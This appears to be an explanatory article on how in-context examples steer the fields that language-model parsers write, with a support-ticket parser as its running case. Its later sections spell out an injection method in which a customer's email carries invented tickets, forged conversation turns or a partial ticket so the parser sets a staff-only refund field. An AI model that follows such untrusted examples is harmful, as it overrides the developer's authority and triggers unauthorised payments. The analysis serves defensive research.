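# How in-context examples can steer the structured output of language models

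## Parsing models, output schemas and examples in the input

A parsing model, or parser, is a language model that a developer uses to turn free text into named fields for other software to read. The text can be customer emails, sick-leave requests or radiology reports, for example. The developer usually wants the fields as JSON, a plain-text format for data, and often includes a few worked examples in the model's input to show the desired output. These examples influence which fields the model writes and what it puts in them. However, the text to be parsed is in the same input, and whoever wrote it can include examples too. If the parser follows those examples, it may write fields that this person has no right to set, and the output doesn't show where those fields came from.

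### From the prompt to the fields

Before a parsing model runs, ordinary application code assembles a prompt, which is everything the model receives for one request. The prompt contains the developer's instructions, usually a description of the output, sometimes examples, and then the text to parse. The model reads the prompt as tokens, chunks that for text are typically a word or part of one, and writes its reply one token at a time, with each token depending on all those before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a very simple sample prompt. It has two lines of instructions to extract information from a customer's email and reply only with valid JSON, followed by four fields (intent, urgency, product mentioned and a one-sentence summary) and a space for the email.

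The reply should be a JSON object, which is a list of field names, called keys, each with a value, enclosed in curly brackets. Code then turns the reply into a data structure and uses it. A schema is the formal list of the fields an output may or must contain, with their types, for instance that an order number is text and an approval is true or false. In OpenAI's guide to Structured Outputs, its feature for making replies follow a schema, the sample program sends the model a sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair on Friday and gets back an event with a name, a date and a list of participants. A calendar program could file that event without anyone reading the sentence.

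Model providers divide the prompt into messages with different roles. OpenAI's *prompt engineering* guide compares the developer message to a function in a programming language and the user message to the function's arguments. The science-fair program follows this pattern by putting the instruction to extract the event in a system message (OpenAI's older name for the developer message) and the sentence in the user message. But this means the text to be parsed arrives in a role that people also use to give instructions, which providers train their models to follow with lower priority than the developer's.

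### A support-ticket parser

For example, an online shop might parse its customers' emails into support tickets using a schema with four fields. A customer's email may determine `customer_name`, `order_id` and `issue`, but only staff may set `refund_approved`. When that field is true, the shop's payment software sends the refund. The schema includes it because staff open tickets and record their decisions in the same system. The field is optional, and tickets created from customers' emails should omit it.

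Suppose this email arrives:

> Hello, this is Dana Whitlock. Order 48213 came yesterday and the lid of the kettle is cracked. Could I have my money back?

A correct output is:

```json
{
  "customer_name": "Dana Whitlock",
  "order_id": "48213",
  "issue": "Kettle arrived with a cracked lid; customer asks for a refund"
}
```

When Dana asks for a refund, the parser correctly records the request under `issue`, because she is allowed to ask for one but someone else decides whether to grant it.

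An unauthorised field is one that the parser writes even though the application's policy does not let the author of the text set it. If the parser adds `"refund_approved": true` to Dana's ticket, it has written a reserved field, which is in the schema but which only a more trusted party may set. If it adds `"account_credit": 50`, a key that is not in the shop's schema, it has written an undeclared field. The harm from an undeclared field depends on the code behind the parser. A program that reads only the schema's keys will ignore the credit, but one that copies the whole object into a database may store it, and a later program may pay it out. The same key can be reserved or undeclared, depending on the schema. If the shop had kept `refund_approved` out of the parser's schema and let staff set it in another system, it would be an undeclared field in Dana's ticket.

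A permitted field can also hold a false value. Suppose the output gives `order_id` as 48231, which is another customer's order. Dana is allowed to supply an order number, so the problem is only that the number is wrong. She may have lied or mistyped it, or the model may have misread it, but in each case the shop can find the error by checking its order database. The case is less clear if the parser writes "Refund approved by the manager" under `issue`. Dana may set every field in that output, yet a hurried clerk, or a second model that reads the ticket, could mistake the sentence for a decision.

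Researchers who study accuracy rank these errors differently from someone worried about authority. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, tested 22 open models, with GPT-4o as a reference, on 995 office messages, including IT support tickets with five fields. To choose between prompting methods, they gave 10 points for a flawless output and deducted 1 for each wrong value or extra key, 2 for each missing key or value, and 15 for a reply that failed altogether. Treating an extra key as one of the mildest errors is sensible when nobody is attacking the parser, since most programs can ignore unexpected keys. But if a shop issues refunds based on `refund_approved`, one extra key could cost it more than many missing ones. Their totals also combine extra keys with wrong values, so they do not show how often a model added a key.

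### Why valid JSON can still be unauthorised

OpenAI has two settings for JSON output. According to its guide, JSON mode ensures that a reply is valid JSON but not that it matches a particular schema. Structured Outputs also ensures that the reply matches the schema, except in cases such as a refusal or a reply that hits the length limit. One way to guarantee a match is constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema. Dana's ticket with `"refund_approved": true` would pass both settings, because it is valid JSON, the field exists and `true` is a legal value for it. The constraints that OpenAI supports cover types, patterns, ranges and lengths, but not who may set a value.

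The same guide also requires developers to forbid keys that are not in the schema, which rules out `account_credit`. They must mark every field as required too, but they can approximate an optional field by letting its type include null, the JSON value for "nothing here". The shop would need to make `refund_approved` a required field that allows null. Every ticket would then include the field, and null would be the correct value for a ticket based on a customer's email. If the developer forgot to allow null, the model would have to write true or false about a refund that no one had yet considered.

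The benchmark shows that guaranteeing the structure of an output can leave its content no better. Tenckhoff and colleagues compared a prompt containing the schema and an example with the same prompt plus schema enforcement through the API. Across all the models combined, enforcement cut outright failures from 1,597 to 18, but wrong values and extra keys rose from 14,171 to 20,652, and the number of flawless outputs hardly changed (7,791 without enforcement and 7,646 with it). Part of the rise in errors is probably an artefact, because replies that used to fail outright now had values to mark wrong. That cannot be the whole explanation, because for one model, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, flawless outputs fell from 433 to 364. The models were mostly small, open and well behind current ones, and none of the messages was hostile, so these rates are little guide to how a parser would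 perform under attack today.

OpenAI itself warns that Structured Outputs "can still contain mistakes". Among the remedies it suggests is to put examples in the system instructions.

### Examples as ordinary practice

An in-context example is a sample input paired with its output, placed in the prompt to show the model what to do. Many papers call it a demonstration, and developers call a prompt that contains such examples a few-shot prompt. The advice to use them has lasted through several generations of models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide that covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, describes examples as "one of the most reliable ways to steer Claude's output format, tone, and structure". It also recommends varying the examples, so that the model does not pick up unintended patterns, and using tags to separate them from instructions.

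In an extraction example from Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, the developer asks for the technical specifications of a Google Pixel 7 in JSON and gives no schema. Without an example in the prompt, the output has five keys, each with a capital letter: network, RAM, processor, storage and color. To get lower-case keys, the developer adds one example about a Wi-Fi router. The new output has lower-case keys and also a sixth field, `product`, which appeared in the router example but not in the instruction. This is documentation with one output per prompt, not an experiment, but it illustrates how an example can steer the structure of the output, here in a way the developer welcomes.

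Examples can also make a parser output less. LangChain's *How to use reference examples when doing extraction*, a guide from a widely used library for building language model applications, runs Gemini 2.5 Flash five times on a sentence about the solar system, with a schema for people. Without examples, three runs returned a person named "earth". With two examples in the prompt, one of them a text about the ocean paired with an empty list, none did. Five runs on one sentence prove very little. The library inserts each example as a made-up conversation, with the sample text in the same role as the real text that follows.

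In some tools, the field names come largely from the examples. Goel and Kiraly (2025), in *Introducing LangExtract*, present a Google library in which a developer defines an extraction task with a short prompt and a few examples. Their prompt for a passage of Shakespeare asks for "meaningful attributes", but the attribute names, such as `emotional_state` and `feeling`, appear only in the example. In a community port of LangExtract, the class name in an example becomes the JSON key in the model's reply.

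### Who controls the examples

In the simplest arrangement, the examples are part of the developer's fixed prompt, so the developer controls them as fully as the rest of the program. OpenAI recommends usually putting examples in the developer message, and it now advises developers to keep prompts in application code, where changes go through review and tests. It plans to shut down its older service for reusable prompts on November 30, 2026.

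An example store is a collection from which the developer's application picks examples for each prompt. Control over the examples is looser here. Google Cloud's *Example Store overview* describes a product in which a new example takes effect as soon as someone uploads it, without a code change or new release, and several applications can share one store. Anyone with permission to upload can therefore change the examples a parser receives. Google also advises adding examples after "adversarial or unexpected user queries", so a customer's wording may enter the store if an employee copies it. Google Cloud's *Retrieve examples* includes a search that picks stored examples by their similarity to the user's query, so customers who can't write examples can still make some more likely to appear by wording an email in a certain way.

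The user's message can contain examples. In the shop's case the message is the email, and the customer controls every word of it. Dana could paste in an invented earlier email, followed by an invented ticket that includes `"refund_approved": true`. The remaining source of examples is documents and tool results. A tool is a program that the model or the application can call, such as a web search or a database query. If the shop's parser also reads attachments, a courier's web page or notes on past orders, whoever wrote that material, such as the courier or an earlier customer, controls the examples in it. All of this is untrusted text, meaning any part of the model's input written by someone whom the application has not authorised to instruct the model, even an honest customer.

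### The attacker's position

Prompt injection is text supplied as data that the model treats as instructions from its developer or user. In *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data, such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. In a direct injection, the attacker is the end user and writes into u, while in an indirect injection, an outsider writes into part of d. The shop's parser has features of both. The shop operates the parser, and the customer is an outsider whose email is data, but a developer who follows the usual pattern puts that email in u.

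OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* sets out a chain of command that assigns an authority level to each instruction. Damianakis and Psounis, in a survey that summarises several vendors' documents, put text quoted inside a user message on the lowest tier, which has no authority, alongside web pages and uploaded files. These rules describe how models should behave, but the same survey cites measurements in which widely used models do not reliably separate instructions from data.

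The attacker considered here writes only part of the model's input. He can send emails or plant documents as often as he likes, but he cannot change the model, the schema, the application's code, the developer's prompt or the example store. Damianakis and Psounis assume that he knows the type of application but not the exact wording of its system prompt. In the shop's case, he would have to guess the field's name, which may not be hard if it is something like `refund_approved`. They formally define the attacker's goal as finding the text x that maximizes the probability, over the model's random variation, that the reply meets his objective. Here the objective would be a ticket with an approved refund, and since emails are free, text that works one time in twenty may be good enough.

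Some experiments give the attacker more access than this, typically the ability to rewrite the developer's own examples. This requires write access to the prompt or the example store, so a high success rate in these experiments does not apply to an attacker who can only send an email.

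## How examples change what a model writes

At each step of its reply, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An example in the prompt changes the text but not the weights. Researchers call the resulting change in behaviour in-context learning, although the model keeps nothing from it for the next request.

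*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives a simple example. The words "Marie Curie was" could be followed by her profession or place of birth, among other things. But if the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" come first, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives its highest probability to "Polish", even though the prompt contains no instruction to give nationalities. Similarly, the router example in Google Cloud's documentation made lower-case keys the likely choice without an instruction to use them.

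### Examples as evidence about the task

A model trained only to predict ordinary text can do this, Xie and colleagues argue, because documents are coherent. A short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that predicts such text well must use the opening sentences to infer what kind of document it is in. They call whatever governs the document a latent concept. A prompt full of examples differs from ordinary text, since biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", but its lines still share a concept that the model can infer in the same way. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, credits Xie and colleagues' paper as the first to treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means using Bayes' rule to revise a probability in the light of evidence.

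The rule is simplest with two possibilities: c, the task that the examples show, and c′, anything else. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use this form, where x stands for the examples:

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of c after the examples. The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds of c before any examples. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the examples are if c is the task than if it isn't. When the examples are independent given the task, this ratio is the product of one ratio per example.

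Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would write lower-case keys 10% of the time without examples, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that each example with lower-case keys is six times as probable if lower case is the convention as if it is not. One example then brings the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. A second brings the probability to 80% and a third to 96%. Each example multiplies the odds by six, but the probability rises by 30 percentage points, then 40, then 16, so it follows an S-shaped curve.

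Xie and colleagues proved that a model could learn from examples in this way, assuming that every training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. This happens when each example provides more information about the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. Longer examples provide more information, and in small models they trained on synthetic text, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The models' ability to learn from examples also depended on the training text having latent concepts.

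### Objections to the Bayesian account

Researchers disagree about whether real models follow Bayes' rule. If a set of examples has no natural order, a Bayesian learner should make the same prediction whatever order they come in. But Xie and colleagues' synthetic models were sensitive to order, as GPT-3 had been before them. A Bayesian learner should also satisfy the martingale property, which means that if it generates some missing cases and then predicts the next one, its prediction should on average be the same as before, because the generated cases contain no new information.

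Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the martingale property into statistical tests. They gave models 50 results from a possibly biased coin and had them continue the series. Over the next 25 results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, more models drifted out of that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version in words, about patients with or without a symptom and a disease. Falck, Wang and Holmes conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

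That conclusion is fair for exact inference, but it applies only in a limited way to a parser. The models failed most often when they produced long series from their own output, whereas a parser reads a fixed set of examples and writes one short object. The models are also several generations old, and the researchers deliberately chose artificial data.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, instead tested whether a Bayesian formula predicts the effect of adding examples better than other formulas do. They used seven Gemma and Llama models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and safety tests. The average relative error of the four formulas they compared ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did better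 on small models trained on synthetic text when it had to predict the remaining 95% of a curve from the first 5%, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best formula. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian reading but do not prove it, since other formulas fit about as well. The odds formula is therefore best treated as a good approximation of how models behave, regardless of their internal mechanism.

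### How a network continues a pattern

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network responsible for this. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers and found pairs of heads, in successive layers, that continue repeated sequences.

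Suppose the prompt contains token A followed by token B, and A has just appeared again. When the network processed B, a head in an earlier layer recorded at B's position that the previous token was A. At the second A, a head in a later layer compares the current token with these records, finds the match at B's position and copies B forward, which makes B more likely to come next. The later head is called an induction head. It works even on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the text's meaning. In a parser's prompt, an example ticket has an opening bracket followed by `"customer_name"`. When the parser then writes an opening bracket, an induction head would make `"customer_name"` likely to come next.

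Copying can't fully explain how examples work, because models also apply rules to words that the examples never mention. "Polish", for instance, appears nowhere in the Marie Curie prompt. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson ran models on prompts with several examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital. They recorded the activations, the network's intermediate numbers, at the last token in one of the middle layers. Then they ran the model on a new country with no examples and inserted the recorded activations at the corresponding place. The model often still gave the right capital. The activations evidently contained a compact representation of the task, which the researchers call a task vector. Other researchers build a closely related representation, called a function vector, from the outputs of particular attention heads.

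Bigelow and colleagues connect such vectors with the odds formula. They used activation steering, in which a researcher averages a model's activations over texts that show some trait, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs. On their account, steering changes the prior odds and examples supply the likelihood ratio, so the two effects should add when the odds are expressed as logarithms. When they varied both, steering shifted the curve for examples left or right by a predictable amount, and a model already close to its turning point could switch behaviour after a small change in either. An outsider who can only send text can't steer activations, but can add examples to a prompt that may already have brought the model close to that point.

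The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from small models or one-word tasks. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that two simplified versions of the induction mechanism reproduce how the effect of examples grows with their number, but did not check whether full-sized models work this way.

### Format, labels and wrong answers

An example shows a model what inputs look like, how an answer is laid out, which answers are possible and which answer goes with which input. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues tested these separately on classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as marking a review positive or negative. When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, accuracy barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. Accuracy depended more on whether the examples showed the set of possible labels,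 typical inputs and the overall format.

Examples with random labels can still help because the models already had some idea of what a positive review is. They needed the examples mainly to find out that the task was to label reviews and that the answer should be one of two words, and random labels convey both. Xie and colleagues' theory also allows for this result, because in their proof the inputs help to identify the task, along with the pairing of inputs with answers.

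Later work limits the finding to short prompts with inconsistent labels. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, report that many examples can override biases from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, while a few cannot. One test swaps labels consistently instead of at random. In the version Bigelow and colleagues adopted from that paper, each example is a sentence of financial news labeled positive, neutral or negative, but the three labels have exchanged meanings. The model has to learn the new mapping from the prompt, despite what it had already learned about those words. Random labels contain no mapping to learn, so Min and colleagues' experiment could not have shown whether models can learn one.

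Even an example with wrong values can teach a model used as a parser which keys to write and how to lay them out. Teaching it a new rule for the values usually takes more examples that consistently follow the rule.

### An experiment with irrelevant examples

Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, tested examples unrelated to the request. The model had to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Except in the baseline, which had no examples, each prompt began with five examples that paired "Think about a number" with an answer. Depending on the condition, the answers were numbers with no particular associations, such as 284, lucky numbers like 777, emergency numbers like 911, codes that white supremacists use, or nonsense words such as "blarn". Abram ran every condition 100 times on three Claude models, with the five answers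 in random order, and counted how many guests were villains, dictators or similar figures.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, chose much the same kinds of guest in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more dark figures in every other condition than in the baseline, even after the lucky numbers. After the extremist codes, a few of its lists consisted entirely of Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 also shifted, but only a quarter to half as much as Sonnet, and it never produced such a list.

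When the examples contained nonsense words, Sonnet 4.6 ignored the plain request about a dinner party in about 40% of its replies and wrote more nonsense. It followed the examples' pattern of a question and then a meaningless word. Abram therefore distinguishes structural contamination, which any examples can cause, from semantic contamination, which depends on what the examples contain. Structural contamination matters more for parsing because it affects the form of the reply. But the requests were for ordinary prose lists with no schema, so the 40% figure can't be applied to JSON output.

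Abram attributes the null result with Haiku to smaller models lacking the cultural associations through which the numbers take effect, and concludes that susceptibility rises with capability. Three models from one company are weak support for this, since they may differ in training as well as size, and the most capable model's output shifted less than the middle one's. Abram suggests that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the examples as irrelevant, or that stronger safety training may have held its replies back, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. The study is a preprint by a single author, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of Sonnet and Opus.

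Betley and colleagues had earlier shown that further training on insecure code could make models behave badly in unrelated conversations. They also put up to 256 examples of such code in GPT-4o's prompt and saw no similar effect. Abram presents the 2026 experiment as a revision of that finding, but it used different models, different examples and a different measure of the outcome, so both results could be correct.

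### How the effect grows with the number of examples

Anil and colleagues measured how quickly a model takes up a behaviour as examples of it accumulate. In their experiments the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated behaviour followed a power law:

−log P ≈ C·k^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives the demonstrated reply, and k is the number of examples. The negative logarithm of P is zero when the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. C sets how high the curve starts, so a large C means the behaviour is improbable with few examples. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls, so it measures how quickly the model learns from examples. K is the level the curve approaches as k grows. If K is zero, enough examples can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1.

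With C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (again invented values), the reply has a probability of about 2% after one example, 14% after four, 37% after 16, 61% after 64 and 78% after 256. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the negative log-likelihood. Each additional example therefore raises the probability less than the earlier ones did, but later examples still help.

Anil and colleagues also tested the law on six harmless sets of questions and found the same pattern: LogiQA (logical reasoning about short passages), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun), TriviaQA (trivia), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CREAK (whether claims about well-known people and things are true). The form of the law may well apply to structured output too, but none of these tasks has structured output, so C, α and K would have to be measured again.

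On many tasks, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α, meaning they learned faster from examples. When the researchers translated the labels that mark who is speaking, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", C changed substantially but α hardly did. A model can evidently learn from examples that don't look like its own conversations.

Bigelow and colleagues later examined how many examples it takes to change a model's answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and two other models of similar size up to 128 examples of someone with a particular outlook answering whether a given statement was something they would say. They then asked the model the same kind of question about itself. The outlooks included narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning, which the model was unlikely to express without examples. Each outlook had a set of 1,000 questions. "Yes" matched the outlook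 for half of them and "No" for the other half, so a model that always agreed would match only half the time. The researchers read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model.

At first, extra examples barely changed the probability of the matching answer. The probability then rose quickly, usually around the point where it passed one half, and finally levelled off. The odds formula predicts this S shape, but it needed a correction because later examples added less evidence than early ones. With that correction, its predictions for steering strengths not used in the fitting correlated with the models' actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five main outlooks.

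A test with a handful of examples can be misleading. If five examples have no visible effect, examples like these may not affect the model, or five may be too few and another 20 would make a large difference. Partly for this reason, Anil and colleagues measured log-probabilities, which show a change while the behaviour is still too rare to appear in a sample of replies.

### When training resists the pattern

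After pretraining, providers train their models to follow instructions and avoid certain behaviour. Anil and colleagues found that this training raised C in the scaling law, which made the behaviour less likely at first, but did not reduce α, so each further example still made it more likely. Training aimed specifically at resisting such examples gave the same result. Long runs of examples can therefore bring out behaviour that providers have trained a model to avoid, which is one form of jailbreaking.

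Raising C still helps. In the invented case above, doubling C from 4 to 8 means it takes four times as many examples to reach any given probability. Anil and colleagues think that ordinary safety training is enough to deal with short sets of examples but fails when the prompt has room for very long ones.

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered the prior odds of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples both versions came to treat it as the task. Their experiments with small synthetic models show that training can do more than change the prior odds. Light further training mostly changed those odds, but direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, also changed what the model had learned about each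 task, with some damage to the preferred task.

Training can also make examples redundant. Once Anil and colleagues had trained a model enough to give harmless replies, adding more examples of harmless replies to the prompt no longer made such replies more likely. Similarly, a parser that already writes a format reliably may gain nothing from more examples of it, though examples of a different format could still change its output.

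All of these results concern behaviour that a provider can anticipate and train against, unlike one shop's rule that only its staff may set `refund_approved`. Only the developer's prompt, or more general training about whose text to follow, can make a model resist an example that sets that field.

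## How examples in untrusted text can add fields to a parser's output

Examples influence which keys a model writes, and anyone who can email the shop can put examples in its parser's prompt, so it seems a customer could get `refund_approved` into a ticket this way. This is an inference from related results, all of which differ from the shop's case in ways that matter. Apparently nobody has published a direct test, which would parse the same emails with and without examples in them, changing nothing else, and count the tickets that contain an unauthorised field.

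Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, planted text in web pages that a ChatGPT chatbot then summarised. When the text falsely presented the material before it as an example, the chatbot carried out the attacker's task in 121 of 168 attempts, compared with 4 of 136 for an older trick that fakes the end of the chatbot's answer. The researchers counted actions rather than output fields. The planted text also ended with a command that they didn't test on its own, so their comparison can't show how much the example framing added.

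He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, tested a set-up closer to a parser's. They attacked classifiers that judged whether a text was negative in tone, toxic or promoting something illicit. Each classifier was a language model with labelled examples in its prompt. In one of the three kinds of attack, the text under review imitates the layout of the developer's examples, which blurs the boundary between the two. The attacker couldn't query the classifier beforehand. The highest success rate across the three kinds was 95.3%, but success meant only a wrong label, since the classifiers had to answer with one of two labels and couldn't add a field.

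### From the email to an extra key

He and colleagues write a prompt with examples as

P = [t; D; x]

where t is the developer's instruction, D is the developer's examples and x is the text to process. Suppose a customer's email opens with several invented emails, each followed by an invented ticket, and closes with a real complaint. Call the invented pairs D′ and the complaint x′. The prompt becomes

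P = [t; D; D′; x′]

and the invented pairs sit just where more examples from the developer would. The tickets in D have the fields `customer_name`, `order_id` and `issue`. Those in D′ have the same three fields followed by `refund_approved`, which is set to true.

A person would see that the invented tickets are part of the customer's email. The prompt usually marks this for the model, for example with a new message role or a pair of tags around the email. But the model receives these markers as tokens alongside the rest of the prompt. They can make it less likely to follow the invented tickets, but they don't isolate those tickets from the rest of the prompt. On Xie and colleagues' account, D′ is additional evidence that the document is one whose tickets have four fields. An induction head could have the same effect more simply, by copying whatever followed `issue` in earlier tickets.

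The parser then fills in the name, the order number and the complaint from x′, probably correctly. Both sets of examples have the same structure up to the end of `issue`. After that, the developer's tickets close the object with a bracket, while the customer's continue with a comma and another key. The parser has to do one or the other, and if it writes the comma and `refund_approved`, the examples in D′ make `true` the likely value.

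Schema enforcement would not help here and could make the result more certain. The ticket already contains the three permitted fields, so `refund_approved` is the only key in the schema that the parser hasn't used. If the constrained decoder blocks undeclared and repeated keys, the parser can write only `refund_approved` after a comma, so the customer's examples only have to make the comma likely.

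With OpenAI's Structured Outputs, every ticket contains the key, so the examples can only influence whether its value is null, true or false. To find unauthorised fields, the shop would have to count the tickets where the value is not null.

### The same choice in log-odds

The odds formula can quantify this, and it is easier to use with logarithms because evidence that multiplies the odds adds to their logarithm. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half and negative when p is smaller.

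The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that when an email contains no examples, the parser adds `refund_approved` after `issue` 1% of the time, so the log-odds are ln(0.01 / 0.99), or about −4.6. Suppose each example in the email adds 1.2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Four examples would then raise the log-odds by 4.8 to about +0.2, a probability of about 55%.

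| Examples in the email | Log-odds of the extra field | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 1 | −3.4 | 3% |
| 2 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 3 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 4 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 5 | +1.4 | 80% |

The probability again follows an S-shaped curve. It rises by only about two percentage points with the first example but by 28 with the fourth, so a developer who tested the parser with one example could easily miss the effect.

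A low initial error rate provides limited protection. An error rate of 1% would be far too high for a shop that pays refunds automatically, so suppose the developer improves the prompt until the rate is 0.01%, which lowers the log-odds to −9.2. If each example still adds 1.2, the attacker needs eight examples instead of four to push the probability of the error above one half. Making the error a hundred times rarer in ordinary use therefore only about doubles the length of the email the attacker has to write.

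The payment software acts only if the value is also `true`. If the parser writes the key 55% of the time and follows it with `true` in 95% of those cases, the chance of a false approval is 0.55 × 0.95, or about 52%. When the value is `false`, the payment software does not act, but the output still contains an unauthorised field, and a `false` that overwrites a genuine approval would deny a customer her refund.

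Whether the field appears also depends on how the software picks tokens. Many developers set a parser to always choose the most probable token, so that its output varies less. If the field's presence depended on a single token, it would then never appear with three examples and always appear with four. If the software sampled according to the probabilities, even two examples would produce the field in one ticket out of ten.

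### Why real examples may not add up

The calculation treats every example as separate evidence, but invented tickets are usually near-copies of one another, so a second ticket adds little new information. Bigelow and colleagues had to correct their odds formula for this kind of diminishing effect, and the scaling law that Anil and colleagues found also implies that later examples add less than early ones. An attacker might reduce this loss by varying the examples, but nobody has measured this for JSON keys.

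The starting point also depends on the email. Dana asks for her money back, so a refund field is probably more likely than it would be for a message about delivery times. The developer's own examples make the field less likely, since none of them has it. The 1% already includes their influence, but that influence may change when a second, conflicting set of examples follows them.

A more serious problem is that the sum assumes the model counts the email's examples as evidence about its own task. It may instead treat them as part of the customer's text, in which case they are evidence only about what the customer wrote. One can represent this uncertainty by splitting the probability in two:

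P(extra field) = w·a + (1 − w)·b

The probability that the output contains the extra field is wa + (1 − w)b, where w is the probability that the model treats the examples as showing how to write the ticket it outputs, a is the probability of the extra field if it does, and b is the probability if it doesn't. With w = 0.1, a = 0.95 and b = 0.01, the total is about 10%. More examples of the same kind can raise a to nearly 1, but that adds almost nothing to the total. To get much above 10%, the attacker would have to raise w, for instance by making the examples look more like the developer's. The attack on prompt layout by He and colleagues can be read as an attempt to do this.

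Training models to give less authority to text from users or documents should lower w, and so should clear boundaries in the prompt. Even so, a 10% chance per email would be a problem for the shop. If the attempts were independent, someone who sent 20 such emails would have about an 89% chance of getting the field into at least one ticket.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply. The model may then decide whether to add the extra field while writing a sentence about what the ticket should contain, before it reaches the comma. It could correctly write that the invented tickets came from the customer, or wrongly write that approved refunds are part of the format. The log-odds at the comma would be extreme in both cases and would be little help in working out how the model reached its decision.

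### Three forms that need no command

Besides listing complete pairs of emails and tickets, the customer could present the pairs as earlier turns in a conversation, so that the tickets look like the parser's own output. Or he could include a single partly filled-in ticket and leave the model to complete it.

| Form | What the untrusted text contains | Why the extra field becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
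| Worked examples | Pairs of emails and tickets, with no labels for the speaker | They resemble the developer's examples of the task |
| Forged conversation turns | The same pairs, with labels that mark who is speaking | They resemble tickets that the parser has already written |
| Partly filled structure | One ticket in which the reserved field has a name but no value | A value is what normally follows a field name |

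When a developer has told a model to write a ticket, an example in untrusted text can change which fields the model includes without giving it a command. An injected command works only if the model obeys whoever wrote it, but an example can work even on a model that obeys only the developer, if the model mistakes the example for a guide to the format the developer wants.

For the same reason, an instruction such as "ignore any commands in the customer's email" doesn't clearly cover examples, and a filter that looks for commands may miss them. The shop also can't reject every email that contains something like a ticket, because an honest customer might quote an old one. Suppose staff approved a refund for Dana last year, and she pastes in that ticket to show how they handled a similar problem. Her email now contains `refund_approved` with the value true, although she isn't trying to set the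 field. By the invented figures above, one such ticket would raise the probability of the field only from 1% to 3%, but the shop receives far more honest emails than hostile ones.

Damianakis and Psounis put the first two forms in separate places in PIAtlas, the taxonomy at the centre of their survey. PIAtlas classifies prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text, not by the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. The sub-technique "worked examples" covers input-output examples without role labels, from which the model generalises. It belongs to the Instruction Manipulation class, under indirect phrasing, a technique in which the attacker avoids plain commands to evade filters that detect them.

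"Fabricated dialogue" belongs to a different class, Structural Spoofing, which covers text that imitates a trusted source. One of its sub-techniques, many-shot demonstrations, uses a large number of invented exchanges in which the assistant complies. The two forms therefore differ in whether the examples have speaker labels. If Anil and colleagues' finding about such labels also holds for parsers, the labels would make an attack more or less effective at the start, but adding examples would have much the same effect in both forms.

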